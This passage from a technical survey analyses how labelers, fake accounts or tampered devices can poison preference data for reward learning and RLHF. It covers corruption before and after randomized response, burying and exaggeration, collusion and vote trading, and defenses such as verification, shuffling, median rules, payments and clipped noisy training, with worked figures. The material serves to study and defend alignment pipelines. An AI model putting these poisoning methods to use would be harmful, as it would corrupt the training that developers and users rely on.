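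The √d penalty doesn't necessarily apply to training a reward model. Developers usually train one by averaging gradients, which are lists of small adjustments to the model's parameters, calculated from each comparison. Cheu and colleagues give a procedure for averages of this kind that keeps the attackers' effect close to m/(εn) regardless of the number of parameters, though the ordinary random error still grows with that number.

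In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) studied attackers who create fake accounts to promote particular items. They found that stronger privacy makes the attack more effective. In their tests on three datasets, fake accounts amounting to 5% of users could push ten randomly chosen items into the procedure's list of the 15 most popular. They quote black-market prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account, so a few hundred accounts might cost less than $200.

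Simple defenses worked only some of the time. Against one procedure, the attack raised the combined estimated share of ten items by 1.58, which is impossible for real shares because they add up to 1. Forcing the estimates to add up to 1 cut the gain to 0.46, and checking the messages for suspicious patterns cut it almost to zero. Against another procedure, the attackers still gained 0.43 when the collector used both defenses. When each labeler sends a single binary answer, there is hardly any pattern to detect, because honest labelers routinely send either answer.

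### Corruption before and after randomization in preference learning

These results concern averages and frequencies, but the same problem arises in training a policy. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* compares corruption before and after randomization. In the first case, someone corrupts a share α of the labels before the devices randomize them, as when labelers lie but their software works properly. In the second, the devices randomize honest labels and someone then corrupts the results, for instance by hacking the software or altering the stored messages.

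The analysis assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output. If the comparisons also provide information about every weight, the error in the learned weights is at most of order

- α + c(ε)/√n when corruption comes first, and
- c(ε) · α + c(ε)/√n when randomization comes first.

At ε = 0.2, corrupting 1% of the labels adds 0.01 to the first bound and 0.1 to the second, before multiplying by constants that can be large. Without the second assumption, √α replaces α in both bounds.

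The extra factor comes from the training formula. To correct for the random flips at ε = 0.2, the developer replaces a received label of 1 (for A) with 5.5 and a received label of 0 (for B) with −4.5. A true label of 1 then averages 0.55 × 5.5 − 0.45 × 4.5, which is about 1, and a true label of 0 averages 0. Changing a label before randomization moves this average by 1, because the flips weaken the change tenfold and the correction restores it. Changing a label after randomization moves the value by 10, because the correction enlarges a change that the flips didn't weaken. A label's influence on the scores is always between 4.5 and 5.5 with this formula, whereas in ordinary training it is at most 1 and falls when the model already agrees with the label.

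The problem remains when the model is fitted in another way. Wu and colleagues leave the noisy labels unadjusted and look for the rewards that make them most probable. For a single pair at ε = 0.2, a rise in the share of messages for A from 51% to 52% still implies that true support rose from 60% to 70%.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis* also includes a small experiment with GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019. GPT-4o generated 1,697 comparisons between a risky and a cautious answer to a financial question, with the cautious answer always labeled as better. The researchers randomized the labels, corrupted 10% of them, and trained with a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for random flips. Another language model then judged the trained model's outputs against those of the model before preference training.

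| ε | Win rate with corruption first | Win rate with randomization first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% (± 5.1) | 65.4% (± 5.0) |
| 0.5 | 64.4% (± 2.8) | 58.6% (± 2.6) |

The differences are in the predicted direction, and the gap is larger at the smaller ε. But each figure averages only five runs, and at ε = 1 the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. The attack was also mild, since it made randomly chosen labels wrong. Based on the description of the setup, about 40% of labels would end up wrong at ε = 0.5 when corruption comes before randomization, and 44% when it comes after. The test therefore shows that a few more wrong labels do more harm, but not what a determined attacker could achieve.

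*SquareχPO* extends the comparison to policies that don't depend on weighted sums, such as neural networks. Its bounds contain √α when corruption comes first and √(c(ε) · α) when randomization comes first. With α at 1% and ε = 0.2, these terms are 0.1 and 0.32. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2025) tightened the terms to α and c(ε) · α for the same algorithm. They also proved that no method can improve on those rates, apart from a factor that depends on how well the data cover good policies. The difference between the two orders is therefore inherent to the problem. They found the same difference when the developer collects new labels during training.

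### Ways to keep the privacy without the extra risk

The simplest remedy is for labelers to trust the developer with their raw answers, and for the developer to add noise once, to the total. In the example with 1,000 labelers and ε = 0.2, the noise on the average would have a scale of 0.01, and ten people who switched their answers could move the average by only 0.02. Under *SquareχPO*, a trusted developer likewise avoids the extra corruption factor, and privacy multiplies the ordinary error by about 1 + 1/√ε, or 3.2, instead of 10. The algorithm isn't practical for large models, because it has to choose at random from all possible policies. A trusted developer also has to store the raw answers, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

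If labelers don't trust the developer, the developer can try to verify that their devices randomize the answers. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the approved program. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, use cryptography instead. The device first commits to an answer and a random number, without revealing either. The developer then sends another random number, and the two numbers together determine the message. The device sends this message with a proof that it followed the procedure. Because the device commits before seeing the developer's number, a labeler can't keep redrawing the noise to get a preferred message.

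Verification doesn't stop a dishonest labeler from refusing to send an unwelcome message. Suppose ten attackers claim to prefer A, while the other 990 labelers are evenly split. On average, 5.5 of the attackers get a message for A and send it, while the rest pretend to have lost their connection. At ε = 0.2, this moves the estimate by about 0.055, compared with 0.1 if they could send whatever they liked and 0.01 if they had to send every message. The attackers could make up for verification by recruiting twice as many people. Sun and colleagues accordingly find that verification doesn't improve the error rate for two-way answers. For some procedures with k options, it reduces the attackers' effect by a factor of about √k and takes less than half a second per person.

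An earlier system, Verity, prevents selective refusal by hiding the message from the device that produces it. Attackers can then only lie about their answers, as in an ordinary survey. But for answers with two options, Verity needs more than 20 minutes of computing on each side, which is impractical for routine feedback. Selective refusal may be less of a problem with hired annotators, since a developer would notice if they kept failing to submit finished work. It could be harder to detect among ordinary users, who often ignore requests for feedback.

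Cheu and colleagues also recommend cryptographic methods that imitate a trusted collector. One is shuffling, in which an intermediary mixes the messages so that the developer can't tell who sent which. The anonymity provides part of the privacy, so each device can add less noise. If devices could keep the true answer 95% of the time, the correction factor would be only 1.1, and a tampered message would do little more harm than an ordinary lie. Another method, multiparty computation, divides each answer among several servers, which add up the answers and the noise without any server seeing a raw answer. These methods fail if the developer secretly works with the intermediary or with enough of the servers.

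For hired annotators, whose raw labels the developer normally receives anyway, the developer should add the noise during training. For users who won't share raw answers, shuffling or multiparty computation is safer than randomized response at a small ε. Where the noise is added matters most for manipulation, and a developer who reports only ε leaves that out. At ε = 0.2, ten dishonest people have the influence of ten if the developer adds the noise after collection, but can have the influence of a hundred if their own devices are supposed to add it.

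## Proofs about voting rules that discourage lying in reward learning

A developer can combine the labels with a voting rule under which a lone liar gains nothing, instead of adding noise. Economists have studied such rules for decades, and several recent papers adapt them to reward learning. The rules can have serious drawbacks, and labelers who coordinate can still manipulate most of them.

### Why ordinary reward learning invites lying

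Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) that when labelers disagree, RLHF in effect combines their preferences by Borda count, the points system described earlier. An and Du note that this happens even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to weigh people's preferences.

A Borda count rewards burying, the lie B's supporters told in the earlier example when they falsely ranked A last. A labeler who prefers A to C can bury A just by picking C whenever the two appear together. This works because comparisons with C affect whether A or B scores higher. It backfires if so many labelers do it that C wins.

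Methods designed for labelers who disagree have a similar weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues study these methods with linear rewards, where the developer describes each output by a list of numerical features and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of those features. Suppose the first feature measures how direct an answer is and the second how polite it is. Labeler 1 cares only about directness, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about politeness, with weights (0, 1). Output a has features (0.5, 0.5), and output b has (0.75, 0). The developer estimates each labeler's weights and chooses the output with the higher total reward.

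| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward, weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1's reported reward, weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2's reward, weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total with honest labels | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total after labeler 1 lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The developer chooses a when the labels are honest, but b if labeler 1 pretends to dislike politeness. This lie raises labeler 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers labeler 2's from 0.5 to 0. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect the least satisfied labeler. If labeler 2's weights are (0.5, 0.5), MaxMin-RLHF chooses a when the labels are honest, which gives both labelers 0.5. After the lie, a appears to give labeler 1 no reward, so the method switches to b.

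One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose 999 of 1,000 labelers care slightly about directness, with a weight of 1/999 each, and output a scores 0.9999 on it. The last labeler cares only about politeness. Output b scores 0.01 on politeness and 0.99995 on a third feature that nobody cares about. If the last labeler claims a weight of 1 on this third feature, b appears to be worth 0.99995 and beats a. Choosing b lowers the true total reward from 0.9999 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to prove that one liar can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

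That attack depends on one person claiming to care 999 times as much as anyone else. A developer could block it by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but this wouldn't stop the lie in the two-labeler example. Labeler 1's false report, scaled down to (0.71, −0.71), still gives b a total of 0.53 against 0.5 for a.

### What exact strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method, meaning one that nobody can manipulate, may perform very badly. In the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/K of the best possible total reward with K labelers, or a thousandth with 1,000 labelers.

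For methods without randomness, the proof uses the classic theorem mentioned earlier, that a strategyproof rule with three or more possible outcomes must let one person decide. Suppose that person values output x at 1 and output y at 0.99, while the other 999 labelers value y at 1 and x at 0. The rule picks x, for a total value of 1, although y would give almost 1,000. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that only chooses between two fixed outputs, but such a rule does badly whenever everyone dislikes both.

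The proof is less complete for methods that use randomness. The preprint treats every strategyproof random rule as a lottery over dictators and rules restricted to two outputs. It then considers labelers who each have a different favorite but all rank the same compromise second and value it almost as much as their favorite. A random dictator never picks the compromise, so the labelers' total value is about 1 instead of almost 1,000.

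However, other strategyproof random rules exist. A developer can draw one labeler at random and toss a coin between that labeler's top two outputs. Labelers do best by answering honestly, because that puts their two favorite outputs into the coin toss. In the example, this rule picks the compromise half the time, for an average total of about 500. The rule doesn't refute the theorem, because it never picks the compromise in a slightly different case, where every labeler has two private favorites and ranks the compromise third. But the written proof doesn't cover all random rules.

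The bound also applies only when there are many possible outputs. If the developer has just four candidate policies and rewards are never negative, picking one at random is strategyproof and achieves on average at least a quarter of the best possible total reward, however many labelers there are. Picking at random is of limited use for a language model, which can give an enormous number of different answers.

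Accepting a small incentive to lie can avoid nearly all of this loss. In the compromise example, suppose the exponential mechanism chooses an output with ε = 0.1, using total reported reward as the score. Even with a million outputs, it fails to choose the compromise less than once in a trillion attempts. The earlier proofs about differential privacy show that a labeler could gain at most 0.05 by lying.

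### Taking the median of labelers' preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof without added noise. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is here the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded picks most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
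2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the labeler's true weights. The region shrinks as the labeler answers more comparisons.
3. Consider every way of choosing one set of weights from each region, and for each choice take the median weight on every feature separately.
4. Rate each policy by the lowest reward that any of these medians gives it, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

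The pessimism in the last step guards against policies that look good only because of estimation errors.

The incentive proof assumes that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere between −1 and 1. If the developer knows the weights exactly, the best policy sets each feature to 1 when its median weight is positive and to −1 when it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature between "more" and "less".

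A labeler who wants more politeness cannot gain by lying about it. If the median weight on politeness is positive, the labeler already has the best possible outcome. If the median is negative even though the labeler reported a positive weight, reporting a larger weight leaves the median negative. The same reasoning applies to each feature, and the labeler's reward is a sum over the features, so honesty is best overall.

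The argument fails without the box, and real features often conflict. For example, an answer can hardly be both very short and very thorough. Suppose the developer can choose only between outputs a and b from the earlier example, and three labelers have weights (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.2). Under the median weights, 0.5 and 0.4, output a scores 0.45 and b scores 0.375, so the rule picks a. If the first labeler reports (1, 0) instead, the second median drops to 0.2 and a's score drops to 0.35, so the rule picks b. By lying, the first labeler raises their true reward from 0.7 to 0.75.

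Even with the box, estimation errors leave some reason to lie. A labeler who slightly favors politeness might appear to dislike it after a few unlucky answers, and exaggerating reduces that risk. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most of order

κ · √(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when those comparisons reveal little about some of the possible policies. Labelers can't change κ, because it depends on the outputs they see and not on their answers.

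Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound, but the bound is high when there are few comparisons. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the proof also multiplies it by about 5. With ten features and the running example's 100 comparisons per labeler, the bound is then 1.6, while the most anyone could gain is 2. With 10,000 comparisons per labeler, it falls to 0.16. These figures leave out κ and a constant that the paper doesn't specify.

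Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeler's best strategies may exaggerate the strength of a preference but never reverse its direction. Such exaggeration doesn't weaken the paper's guarantee about the policy's quality. This is an advantage over the private pricing rule described earlier, where many small lies could add up to a large loss.

### How good the median's policy is

The quality guarantee compares the policy with the one that would give labelers the highest average reward. Its shortfall is at most of order

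√(d/K) + K · κ* · √(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of labelers. In the running example with ten features, it is over 300 before multiplying by κ*, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing it to 1 would take 10 million comparisons from each of the 1,000 labelers.

The factor K looks avoidable when the comparisons cover every feature well. If each labeler's estimated weight on politeness is within 0.1 of its true value, the median estimate is within 0.1 of the true median. The proof has this factor because it corrects the labelers' weights one at a time and adds up K separate errors.

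The first term has a more serious problem, because it relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labelers grows. This is true if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers find safety warnings slightly annoying, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% strongly want them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, but the median is −0.1 however many people take part. The method removes the warnings, while the policy with the highest average reward would include them. So the claim that the method converges to the best policy needs a further assumption about the population.

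Taking the median of each feature can also produce a result that reflects none of the voters' preferences. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) considers three voters with preferences (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every feature is 0. If these are reward weights, a developer who uses the median has no reason to raise any feature, although raising all three would please every voter.

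Medians perform much better when everyone wants the outcome to be close to a personal ideal point. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) studies this problem, measuring each person's loss as the straight-line distance from their ideal. Among strategyproof rules that involve no randomness and treat people alike, taking the median of each coordinate has the best worst-case guarantee for three or more people. The total distance is never more than about 1.55 times the minimum. Everyone loses equally from each extra unit of distance, so a majority that hardly cares can't override a minority that cares ten times as much. With reward weights, people can differ that much in how strongly they care.

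### How the median differs from differential privacy

The median's incentive guarantee gets stronger as each person labels more comparisons, because only estimation error makes lying worthwhile and more labels reduce that error. Under user-level differential privacy, the limit on a labeler's gain from lying depends only on ε. At ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.05 whether the labeler answers 100 comparisons or 10,000.

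The privacy guarantee holds for any kind of reward model, any set of possible policies and any false labels. The median's guarantee needs linear rewards and the box, and it covers only labelers who answer as if they had different weights.

The median also doesn't limit how much one labeler can influence the result. If 500 labelers want more politeness and 500 want less, one additional labeler decides the outcome. That labeler has no reason to lie about their own preference, but a saboteur in the same position can reverse the policy on that feature. When honest labelers mostly agree, however, the median can withstand a large minority of false reports, as described earlier.

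Estimating every labeler's weights separately rules out neural reward models with billions of parameters. The experiments in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* instead use a fixed language model to reduce each answer to 15 interpretable features, few enough to estimate separate weights for 2,387 labelers. According to the paper, its guarantees become approximate if the features leave out something people care about.

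### Voting on each question separately

The same paper also avoids the box by treating the trained model's work as a list of two-answer questions and letting the labelers vote on each one. The developer uses each labeler's reported weights to work out which answer that labeler prefers, and ignores how strongly. The developer can count the votes with any rule, such as majority rule, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen.

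In the proof, a labeler's expected reward is a sum with one term for each question, and an honest vote maximizes every term. Reporting honest weights produces an honest vote on every question, so no other report does better. Exaggeration has no effect because the developer discards the strength of preferences.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about dictators, because that theorem applies only to three or more outcomes and each vote here has two. But a language model chooses among a huge number of possible answers, and reducing them to two is a large simplification. The proof also assumes that the developer knows the reported weights exactly, so it leaves out the estimation errors that make exaggeration worthwhile under the median.

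Random dictatorship is a special case in which the chance of each answer equals its share of the vote. It is strategyproof because a labeler's report matters only if the lottery picks that labeler, who then gets the outcome they reported preferring. The paper proves that, except in borderline cases, a single model can give every labeler the same expected reward as the lottery, so the developer doesn't need to run a thousand different models.

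The paper proves that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable reward when a minority cares much more than the majority, because it ignores the strength of preferences. The table illustrates this with the safety warnings. The policy can set warnings anywhere from −1 (none) to 1 (full), and each figure is the average reward per labeler. In the last column, everyone claims a weight of either −1 or 1.

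| Rule | Honest reports | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Average weight with privacy noise, ε = 0.1 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Median, or majority vote on warnings | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Random dictatorship | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Differential privacy works best when people are honest, because the developer can still use the strength of their preferences. But everyone could exaggerate, just as all the buyers in the pricing example could understate their values. The developer would then lose that information, and the result would be the same as a majority vote.

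Real preferences may be less troublesome than this. The paper tests random dictatorship on people's judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and finds only limited losses of total reward. In the chatbot data, some annotators still did worse than they would have with random answers, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total reward. These calculations assume the labels are honest.

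### Whether ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

As mentioned in the first section, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof in the limit as labels lose their randomness. The two-labeler example shows how this result and that of Kleine Buening and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other.

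Labeler 1 prefers b to a by 0.25. If labelers always pick the output they prefer, labeler 1 already picks b every time, so pretending to dislike politeness would not change their choices.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, labeler 1 honestly picks b only 56% of the time, and the pretense raises this to 68%. Labeler 2 picks b 38% of the time, so the overall share of labels for b rises from 47% to 53%. The paper also concludes that RLHF is manipulable when labels are random in this way, and it proves that a labeler always gains by exaggerating further, so there is no best lie.

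The gain from the lie depends on how the developer turns scores into a policy. A model that gives each answer as often as labelers picked it would choose b 6 percentage points more often after the lie. Most developers instead push the policy toward high-scoring outputs. If the reference policy gives a and b equally often and β is 0.1, the chance of b rises from 23% to 76%. A policy that always picks the higher-scoring output, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, switches from a to b.

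The strategyproof case also requires the training questions to match the ones the model later receives. Real labelers are inconsistent and developers favor high scores, so the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues describe ordinary training better.

### Coalitions and vote trading

When a policy has only one adjustable feature, using the median also prevents coalitions from gaining by lying. Suppose the median labeler wants more politeness. Only people who want less could gain from a change, and they are already reporting negative weights, so exaggerating won't move the median below zero. Nobody who wants more politeness has a reason to help them. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* traces this property, called group strategyproofness, to Moulin's 1980 work.

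With several features, the median loses this protection because labelers can trade votes. Suppose three labelers have weights (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −1), and the policy can set each of two features anywhere from −1 to 1. Both medians are −1, so the policy sets both features to −1. The first two labelers each get a reward of −2, and the third gets 2.

The first two labelers can agree to report (3, 3), so that each supports the feature the other cares about most. Both medians then become 3, and the policy sets both features to 1. The first two labelers each get 2, and the third gets −2.

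Neither could gain by lying alone, and each has a reason to break the agreement. The table gives labeler 1's reward.

| | Labeler 2 reports honestly | Labeler 2 keeps the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 reports honestly | −2 | 4 |
| Labeler 1 keeps the bargain | −4 | 2 |

Labelers 1 and 2 each do better by labeling honestly, whatever the other does. Strategyproofness therefore makes such bargains hard to keep between people who don't trust each other and can't check each other's labels. It doesn't stop one person with many accounts, or a contractor who tells its annotators how to label.

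Vote trading isn't always harmful. In this example, it raises the three labelers' total reward from −2 to 2, because it lets people act on the strength of their preferences. If the third labeler's weights were (−3, −3), the same trade would lower the total from 2 to −2.

Labelers can make the same trade across two separate questions as across two features, and they can also make it under random dictatorship. There, the first two labelers can both ask for (1, 1) instead of their own favorites, which raises each one's expected reward from −0.67 to 0.67. This is a third of the gain they get under the median. Random dictatorship also keeps a group's influence proportional to its size, as described earlier.

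The median is more exposed when the vote is close. If 505 of 1,000 labelers want more politeness, a group that controls six of them can reverse the result with certainty. By the exact group limit given earlier, 1 − e^(−kε/2), differential privacy at ε = 0.1 would let six labelers change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.26. If 900 labelers want more politeness, the median is safe until someone controls about 400 of them, and the privacy guarantee becomes useless well before that point.

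### Payments and accuracy-based weights

Payments can remove the incentive to lie without ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a study by Haoran Sun and colleagues (2024) of payments in the style of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, in which people pay for the loss their reports cause others. In the two-labeler example, labeler 1 gains 0.25 by lying, but labeler 2 loses 0.5. Labeler 1 would have to pay that 0.5 and would end up worse off.

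VCG payments discourage a labeler from lying alone, but they don't stop a group from lying together. Suppose two labelers each value output b at 1, and a third values output a at 10. If the first two each claim that b is worth 100 to them, b wins. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim would have been enough for b to win. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think payments are often impractical. A developer could perhaps charge companies that want to influence a shared model, but it could hardly charge the annotators it hires.

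Other schemes pay labelers when their answers agree with other people's. These schemes don't require knowing the correct answer, but a group can earn the payments without reading anything by agreeing to always pick the first output. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, instead base bonuses on whether an annotator's own answers are consistent with one another, which avoids penalizing unusual tastes. They model a careless annotator as someone who sometimes answers at random, and find that a bonus proportional to measured quality works nearly as well as observing quality directly once the developer checks enough answers. Because the scheme targets laziness, a partisan who always favors the same side would collect the full bonus for being perfectly consistent.

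Where the truth eventually comes out, a developer can reward accuracy with influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider questions such as whether a road is congested, which traffic sensors later settle. Each worker reports a probability. Once the answer is known, the platform multiplies the worker's weight by

1 − α · (report − truth)²,

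where truth is 1 or 0 and α is a small positive number. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, and 0.28 from reporting 0.8. A cruder rule can reward exaggeration. If the platform gave a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, a weight of 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5 and nothing otherwise, reporting 0.8 would double that worker's expected weight from 0.3 to 0.6.

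Over time, Hao and Duan's method becomes about as accurate as the best single worker, and they prove that a median can fail to reach that accuracy. Their definition of truthfulness covers one worker at a time. But each worker's weight depends only on their own accuracy, so workers who only want more weight can't help one another by colluding.

People who want to steer the model have a different aim, and most preference labels can't be checked against a correct answer. If a developer used these weights for both checkable and uncheckable questions, a group could gain influence by answering the checkable ones honestly, then lie about the rest.

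## Algorithms and tests that limit each labeler's influence

Neural reward models learn from comparisons in many small steps, and a developer can limit each labeler's influence at each step. The standard method caps each labeler's contribution and then adds noise. Researchers have tested this method and several variants on language models, but most of these tests applied the protection to single comparisons rather than to all of a labeler's comparisons together.

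### One training step

Each comparison supplies a gradient, the list of small parameter adjustments described earlier. With user-level protection, a training step goes as follows:

1. Average the gradients of each labeler's comparisons.
2. If a labeler's average is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the labelers' clipped averages.
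4. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the sum, then move the parameters in the resulting direction.

Suppose a labeler's average gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5, and the clipping limit C is 0.2. Clipping reduces the gradient to (0.12, 0.16). A labeler who falsifies all 100 comparisons still contributes at most C. If the developer clipped each comparison's gradient separately and then added them, the same labeler could contribute up to 100C.

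Clipping each labeler's gradient to norm C limits what one labeler can contribute, but k labelers who push in the same direction can together contribute kC. If 990 honest labelers split evenly between two opposite directions, their gradients can cancel, and ten coordinated labelers then decide which way the parameters move. Lowering C doesn't help, because it shrinks the honest contributions too.

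The noise has to be large. A labeler who reverses direction changes the sum by up to 2C. Suppose the developer wants to limit that labeler's effect on any outcome's probability to 0.05, the limit at ε = 0.1, over 100 steps that each use everybody's labels. Then σ must be about 160 under the rules for Gaussian noise. The noise in each step has a typical length of about 500C with ten parameters, which is half of the largest sum that 1,000 labelers could produce, and about 5,000C with 1,000 parameters. Learning is still possible because noise partly cancels over many steps while a consistent signal builds up, but these figures help explain why researchers usually train few parameters and accept a larger ε.

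### Why clipping needs noise

Clipping alone can keep each labeler's effect on the scores small, but a small change in scores can still greatly change the policy. Kim and colleagues give the example of two nearly tied outputs. If support for the first rises from just under half to just over half, a policy that always picks the higher-scoring output goes from never choosing the first to always choosing it.

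In the running example, one labeler who switches all 100 labels from B to A could raise A's share from 49.95% to 50.05%. Without noise, this switches the policy from B to A with certainty. With Laplace noise with a scale of 1 percentage point, the chance that the policy chooses A rises only from 47.6% to 52.4%. The policy can still react sharply to the noisy scores, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.

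There is a partial exception for a policy held near a reference model. As explained in the first section, the best such policy chooses output y with probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref · e^(r/β) over all outputs. Suppose a labeler can change every reward by at most Δ. The top of the fraction then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/β), and so does Z. The new policy π′ therefore satisfies

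π′(y) ≤ e^(2Δ/β) · π(y).

This is the exponential mechanism again, with 2Δ/β in place of ε. The randomness in how the policy picks its responses takes the place of added noise. In the near-tie example, the labeler moves each score by 0.002. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the chance of A rises from 49.5% to 50.5%, well within the bound's factor of 1.04.

The bound is useful only if Δ is small compared with β. At β = 0.1, a reward change of Δ = 0.1 gives a bound of 7.4. If k labelers can move the rewards k times as far, the bound becomes e^(2kΔ/β), which grows with k as quickly as the group privacy bound does. Clipping the gradients doesn't guarantee a small Δ, because later training steps can enlarge an early difference in a neural network.

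The bound covers one response at a time, which is enough to limit the gain of a labeler who cares only about the average value of the responses. But anyone who can sample many responses or read the model's probabilities can detect much smaller changes, so the policy as a whole isn't private.

### When each labeler gives many labels

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2024) calculates the cost of protecting a single label when rewards are weighted sums of d features. With n labels, privacy adds an error of order

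- √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1) if labelers randomize their own answers, and
- √d/(εn) if a trusted developer adds the noise.

With ten features, 100,000 labels and ε = 0.1, these come to 0.095 and 0.0003, ignoring constants.

Zhang and colleagues extend this work to n people who each give m labels. Under randomized response, protecting all of a person's labels at a total of ε leaves only ε/m for each label. The correction for the random flips then grows in proportion to m, while having m times as many labels reduces the random error only by √m. The total error is of order

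(d/ε) · √(m/n),

so it doubles when everybody gives four times as many labels.

Their summarization test had 1,800 users, each making 50 comparisons. Splitting a user's ε of 3 across 50 labels gives each label an ε of 0.06, and randomized response then leaves it unchanged with a probability of only 51.5%. By the effective-sample-size formula of Wu and colleagues, the 90,000 randomized labels carry about as much information as 81 ordinary ones. If each user gave a single label instead, the 1,800 labels would carry about as much information as 1,475 ordinary ones.

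More labels per person should help, and the lower bound that Zhang and colleagues prove allows for this. Any method with user-level protection has an error, in the worst case, of at least order

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · n · ε).

The first term is the ordinary sampling error and the second is the error added for privacy. Both shrink as m grows. A person's average over many comparisons varies less than a single answer, so like-minded labelers have similar averages, and a little noise hides the differences between them.

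Their method, AUP-RLHF, uses this closeness. In each step it draws a random batch of labelers, averages each one's gradients, and privately tests whether most of the averages lie within a distance τ of one another. If they don't, training stops. If they do, the method filters out outliers. It keeps a labeler whose average is within 2τ of at least two thirds of the batch, drops one whose average is within 2τ of less than half, and decides at random in between. It then averages the remaining gradients and adds noise proportional to τ instead of the fixed length C. This reduces the noise because τ can shrink like 1/√m. The proven upper bound on the error is larger than the privacy term in the lower bound by a factor of d.

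The accuracy proof assumes that all labelers share the same underlying rewards. If they don't, the method may drop labelers with a minority view as outliers, or stop training. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 50. Suppose 45 labelers in a batch agree closely, while five hold another view and are more than 2τ away from them. The test requires labelers to have, on average, at least 40 people in the batch close to them, counting themselves. Here the average is 41, so the test passes unless noise changes the result, and the method then drops all five. If ten labelers hold the other view, the average falls to 34 and training will usually stop.

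The method can't determine whether the five are saboteurs or an honest minority. A hostile group making up a fifth of the labelers could stop training. A more careful group could stay within 2τ of the majority and keep its full influence, which still grows with its size. The privacy guarantee holds in all these cases, but the policy may not reflect unusual preferences.

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, two small language models. In one task, the models learned to write positive film reviews from 2,500 users' preferences, with ten comparisons per user. At both ε = 3 and ε = 8, AUP-RLHF earned more reward than the other private methods for the same amount of drift from the reference policy.

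The summarization results depended much more on ε. AUP-RLHF's win rate with Gemma-2-2B fell from 63% at ε = 8 to 39% at ε = 3, so private preference training at the stricter setting made the summaries worse.

AUP-RLHF also loses its advantage over the four-step procedure above under strict privacy. With 50 comparisons per person, the effective noise at ε = 8 was 0.19 for AUP-RLHF and 0.75 for the four-step procedure. At ε = 1, it was about 2.4 for both.

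These tests gave every user the same number of comparisons, but a few people may supply much of the data. Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, work out how best to limit such people's influence on an average. Their rule minimizes a bound on the worst error over all possible datasets. For a single average at ε = 0.1, it sets the limit at the number of labels given by the 20th-heaviest contributor. If that person gave 300 labels, nobody can count for more than 300. For someone who gave 3,000 labels, the developer would record each pick of A as 0.55 and each pick of B as 0.45, instead of 1 and 0. Reversing all 3,000 labels would then change the total by only 300.

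The rule helps much less with many averages at once. With 1,000 labelers, ε = 0.1 and more than 50 averages, the privacy noise would outweigh the benefit of the labels in the worst case, so the best choice is to ignore the data.

### Adding noise only to the reward model

Cho and Sun add noise while fitting the reward model to avoid adding it at every stage, and also because a simple reward model's gradients stay small. Direct policy training divides by the probability of a response, so the gradient can be enormous when a response is improbable. The developer then has to clip gradients often, which distorts the training. With a simple reward model, if each output's features have a length of at most L, no comparison's gradient is longer than 2L, so clipping at C = 2L changes nothing.

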